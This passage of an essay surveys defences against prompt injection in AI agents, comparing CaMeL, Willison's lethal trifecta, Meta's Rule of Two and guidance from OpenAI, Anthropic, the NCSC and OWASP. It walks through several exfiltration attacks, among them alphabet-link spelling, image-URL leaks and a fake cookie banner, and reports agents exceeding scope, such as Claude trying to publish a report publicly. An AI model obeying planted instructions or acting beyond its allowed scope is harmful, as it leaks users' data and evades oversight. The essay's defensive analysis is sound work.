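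These tests also used attacks that hadn't been adapted to CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a different defence of this general kind and leaves CaMeL for future work. An adaptive attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but might exploit the remaining influence more effectively.

The policies cause part of the lost usefulness. A strict privacy rule could stop the assistant from forwarding an email to the chief of staff, who was not one of its original readers, until someone wrote an exception. Other tasks don't fit the design. If the user says "deal with whatever my colleagues ask for today", the necessary steps are in the emails, which the planning model is not allowed to see.

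CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text. Because CaMeL checks its policies only as it reaches each tool call, a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole plan for some kinds of violation before the task starts.

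Adapting CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen is harder still. The planning model has to prepare for screens it will never see, such as one with a cookie banner in the way. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found that plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, against five for AgentDojo. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie banner to steer the system to a malicious website, because clicking on a banner was already in the plan. Policies do little to prevent this, since the effect of a click depends on what is under it.

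CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. One agent retrieved the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it wrote a plan that included emailing the data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, 0.0% of attacks then succeeded, compared with 0.2% when each agent was protected separately and 12.9% without CaMeL.

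Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as secret because the program skipped the step that would have changed it. An attacker who can't write the plan would have trouble exploiting this flaw.

### The rest of his advice

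In June 2025, six months before the essay, Schulhoff favoured different defences. He recommended training a model to refuse malicious prompts, especially when a company has a few specific harms in mind. He also suggested training a model to do only one narrow job, which would leave an attacker fewer abilities to exploit. By December his advice to companies was mostly about permissions, containers and CaMeL, and he discussed training mainly as something for AI developers to explore. The change makes sense, since the attacks he worked on with Nasr and colleagues had beaten all three of the training-based defences they tested. In both June and December, he had no faith in prompts that tell the model to ignore attacks.

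He also tells companies to test the connection between the model and the rest of their software, where they might find a loose permission or code running outside a sandbox. He thinks testing the model alone isn't worth their money, because testers will always be able to break it and only its developer can retrain it. This is sensible for a company that has already chosen its model, but one that is still choosing could learn from such tests, because models differ so much in how well they resist attacks.

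Schulhoff wants every team to have someone who understands both AI and security, and he leans towards hiring an AI researcher. He says he has repeatedly seen security staff look at a system like MathGPT without asking what happens if someone tricks the model.

He recommends logging all of the system's inputs and outputs, mainly to learn how people use it and how to improve it. He says there is "nothing you can do" with the logs for security unless you are a leading AI developer. This understates how useful they are, because even though a company can't use its logs to retrain someone else's model, it can use them to find out that its assistant has been copying email to a stranger, then cut off access and warn the people affected.

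Schulhoff considers asking a person to approve risky actions "very good" for security and useful for now. He doesn't expect it to last, because people want an AI that finishes the job without bothering them. The CaMeL paper adds that people who get too many requests start approving them without thinking. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. These problems affect CaMeL too, because it can fall back on asking the user when a policy blocks an action. If users won't tolerate the questions, the developer has to refuse those actions or loosen the policies.

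Finally, he advises companies to think "very long and hard" before deploying an agent. If outsiders could trick it into doing harm and neither CaMeL nor anything similar fits the task, he says, maybe the company shouldn't deploy it.

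## Where do other practitioners agree and disagree with him?

Other practitioners mostly agree with Schulhoff that developers should assume someone will trick the agent, and should limit what it can do afterwards. Simon Willison, Meta, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) all give this advice. Several of them disagree with him about filters, human approval, monitoring and how many systems need protection.

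### Willison's lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison names three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of them. He usually picks the third, because an agent that can't see private data or outside content isn't much use.

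People can easily combine all three by accident. An email tool alone provides all three. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to a model, lets users mix tools from different companies, and no vendor can protect them from the combination they choose. An agent can also leak data without a sending tool, since any web request can carry data out, as in EchoLeak.

Willison distrusts filters as much as Schulhoff does. In an April 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he called 97% effectiveness "a failing grade", because three attacks in 100 would still steal everything. He has said the same of 95% and 99%, so he is using the number to illustrate a standard, not to report how well any product works. The standard makes sense against an attacker who keeps rewriting an email to one victim, but it is too harsh for a filter that faces mass mailings. Willison says even a perfect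 test score wouldn't satisfy him without proof that the attacks no longer work.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, addresses the third part of the trifecta by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answers. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison approves of the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgement. He also takes it as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at higher risk and removed some functionality.

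### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea. It lists three properties an agent can have:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent may have at most two of the three properties. A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has the text it read before, including any planted instructions. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent must not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

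Each of Meta's example agents gives up one property. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so it must ask before booking anything. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms, but in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent that can change a company's internal systems reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also change configuration during a task. For example, it might research on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

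Meta calls prompt injection unsolved and presents the rule as necessary until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions. It doesn't claim that the rule is enough. A user might approve a malicious action without reading it, and developers still need to follow least privilege, giving each program only the access its task requires.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic, governments and OWASP recommend

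OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI's example of an attack is an email that poses as a routine follow-up about restructuring and says the assistant has "full authorization" to send an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time.

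OpenAI says its safety training makes most such attacks fail. For the rest, a mechanism called Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. OpenAI advises other developers to ask what controls they would put on a human in the same job. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI thought the problem might never be fully solved. By March, OpenAI expected that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist manipulation better than a person, though using one might not always be feasible or affordable.

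OpenAI also does automated red-teaming for its browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find attacks so that the company can patch them before criminals use them. Schulhoff's objection to only testing a model doesn't apply here, because OpenAI can also retrain its own.

Anthropic combines model training, automated checks and fixed rules, one of which limits the web addresses Claude's chat assistant may open, to stop it from leaking private data by visiting an address that contains it. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around this rule. Claude could follow links on pages it had already opened, so Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and had Claude spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped Claude from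 following such links. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar hole in November 2025. Its browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one where anyone can record what visitors send. Fixed rules fail too, but programmers can close holes like these for good, which is Schulhoff's distinction between a bug and a brain.

The NCSC's clearest statement comes from one of its technical directors, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in the same month as Schulhoff's podcast. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He says developers should rely on safeguards that don't involve a model, and should not use a language model if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also recommends that while a model processes text from someone, it should have only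 that person's privileges, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

Later government advice is broader. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the NCSC and other allied agencies, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to start with low-risk tasks, expand gradually and keep people overseeing the work. In August, after several incidents in which models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice that stressed sandboxes, human oversight and tightly controlled access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

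OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list comes with a principle called "least agency", which means that an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. Unlike least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, least agency limits what it may do without asking. For example, an assistant might have permission to send email but have to show the user each draft.

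### The email assistant under each rule

Suppose an assistant reads all of a user's incoming email and can send messages to anyone without asking.

| Source | Can developers solve prompt injection? | What to do with this assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Schulhoff | Not with known methods | Use CaMeL or something similar, or don't deploy it |
| Willison | He can't imagine what a proof would look like | Remove one part of the trifecta, usually sending |
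| Meta | Not yet | Require approval, or restrict it to trusted senders or trusted recipients |
| OpenAI | Perhaps never fully | Ask the user, or block the message, when private data would leave |
| David C | Probably never fully | Withhold powerful tools while it reads strangers' email |
| OWASP | Plans for agents that attackers have hijacked | Let it act alone only as far as the task requires |
| Anthropic | Reports very low success rates but admits some risk | Have an automated check review each action |

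None of them would let the assistant send freely without a check. Anthropic's approach is the most permissive, because the check is an AI system and the user may never see the action.

If a developer lets the assistant read and delete email but gives it no way to send anything out, the rules give different results. The assistant passes Willison's test because nobody can steal the data, but it fails Meta's because deleting counts as a change and a planted instruction could empty the inbox.

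If the assistant can send email only to the chief of staff, it satisfies both Meta's rule and Willison's, provided the messages can't leak data some other way. David C's stricter rule would stop the assistant from forwarding the user's email while it reads a stranger's message, because the stranger has no right to forward that email. A developer would have to separate reading from forwarding, roughly as CaMeL does.

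Restricting who an agent can email can also fail. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could include images from outside sites. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could give an attacker links for downloading the user's files.

### Are filters worth having as one layer?

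Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast that he would not deploy guardrails at all. He argued that running every available product would leave a team little time for anything else, and that even one product could make a company overconfident. His essay makes a small exception for very specific guardrails, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors.

OpenAI partly agrees. It says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. David C is more favourable and thinks some techniques make attacks harder. He tells buyers to avoid vendors who claim to "stop" prompt injection and look for those who understand how their product reduces it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists checks on inputs and outputs alongside sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and audit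 logs. Meta offers its own filter, Prompt Guard, as a complement to the Rule of Two, although Nasr and colleagues broke that filter, among others.

The best argument for layers is that an attack has to get past all of them. If a model's training lets through 5% of attacks and a filter misses 20% of those, only 1% succeed. The filter will miss more than 20% if wording that gets past the model also tends to get past the filter, and an adaptive attacker will look for such wording.

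Some evidence on how much a layer adds comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Other checks scan web pages and files for planted instructions. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each:

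| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with minimal restrictions | Attacks that succeeded with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Automated review cut successful attacks on OpenAI's model by about 70%. So few attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models without review that it had almost none left to stop. Both results support layered defences, but Anthropic funded the test, and OpenAI's model did worse in it. The test also used a fixed set of attacks optimised against an older Claude model, and Schulhoff distrusts such tests for good reason.

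Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he suggests an attack that auto mode might miss. A software package's instructions could tell the agent to use a second package, which steals data, to download model files before running the tests. Developers follow instructions like that all the time, so a classifier or a person would have little reason to flag them.

### Do people read approval prompts?

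Meta, OpenAI, OWASP and the government agencies all rely on human approval to some extent. Its advantage over a filter is that the user knows what they asked for. Schulhoff accepts that approval is good for security but thinks people won't put up with it.

Anthropic's data suggests that many already do. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point switched the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Users also approve 97% of permission prompts, but that proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably safe.

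Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers protecting a real project might do better. Even so, a decline that steep is a serious problem for any system that often prompts users for permission.

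Auto mode misses some of the actions it should stop. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it for Anthropic and helped strengthen it, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which auto mode did much worse, missing 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 scenarios where the user's permission was ambiguous. This account is second-hand and appears to concern an earlier version, so it is weak evidence about the current one.

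Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Schulhoff was therefore right about where approval prompts were heading. But an automated filter replaced them, and he says he wouldn't deploy one.

Human approval may remain effective for longer when it is reserved for larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison likewise favours asking for approval only for high-risk actions.

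### Can monitoring catch an attack?

Schulhoff recommends keeping logs but sees no security use for them outside the leading AI developers. David C disagrees. He argues that an attacker will probably need several tries to succeed, and that the early ones may leave failed tool calls that a security team can notice. He recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes.

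This should work best against attackers who have to practise on the target. If they can buy the same assistant and practise on their own copy, their first message to the victim may succeed without any earlier failed calls, and logs would help only after the theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC's position that an organisation shouldn't deploy an agent it cannot understand, monitor or contain.

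### How many systems need limits?

Schulhoff thinks 99% of deployments have no reason to worry about adversarial robustness, while the government agencies want limits on every agent. They differ partly because he is counting systems that an attacker could turn against someone, and the NCSC also considers agents that misunderstand a task or exceed their scope. These can do damage without an attacker. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it.

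Schulhoff's case for a narrower approach rests on most chatbots being harmless, but companies can misjudge what their systems can do. Salesforce's AgentForce, for example, answers employees' questions about sales leads, which the public can submit through a web form. In 2025 researchers put instructions in that form. When an employee asked about the lead, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and sent them out by putting them in an image's web address. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted sites, but one trusted site's registration had expired and the researchers had bought it. Like EchoLeak, this attack worked on the kind of assistant that Schulhoff seems to consider safe.

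Willison shares Schulhoff's fear of a large disaster. He compares the industry to NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, when each successful launch made people more comfortable with a part they knew was unreliable. He admits that he has predicted such a disaster every six months for three years and that it hasn't happened.

### Did the market for guardrails collapse?

On the podcast in December 2025, Schulhoff predicted a "market correction" within a year, perhaps six months, in which revenue "completely dries up" for companies selling guardrails and automated red-teaming. He said large security firms had paid a lot for these companies even though the companies were earning little, which he knew from talking to people who worked there. He expected customers to realise that the products don't work, and said many free tools were better.

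Further acquisitions in 2026 would not refute him, because he was already describing buyers who paid high prices for companies with few sales. Revenue from guardrails and red-teaming would be the proper test, but it could be hard to separate out, because a vendor may sell a guardrail in the same contract as tools he thinks are valuable, such as those for compliance and for finding a company's AI systems.

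Prices for filters appear to be under pressure. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computing that auto mode's classifier uses, and Meta's LlamaFirewall is open source. A company that gets a filter free with its agent has less reason to buy another, though one that uses agents from several developers might still want a single product for all of them.

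Free filters could therefore cause the fall in revenue that Schulhoff predicted, though he expected it to happen because customers gave up on filters. Anthropic has instead made one the default for most of its users. Without the vendors' sales figures for 2026, there is no way to tell whether his forecast was right.
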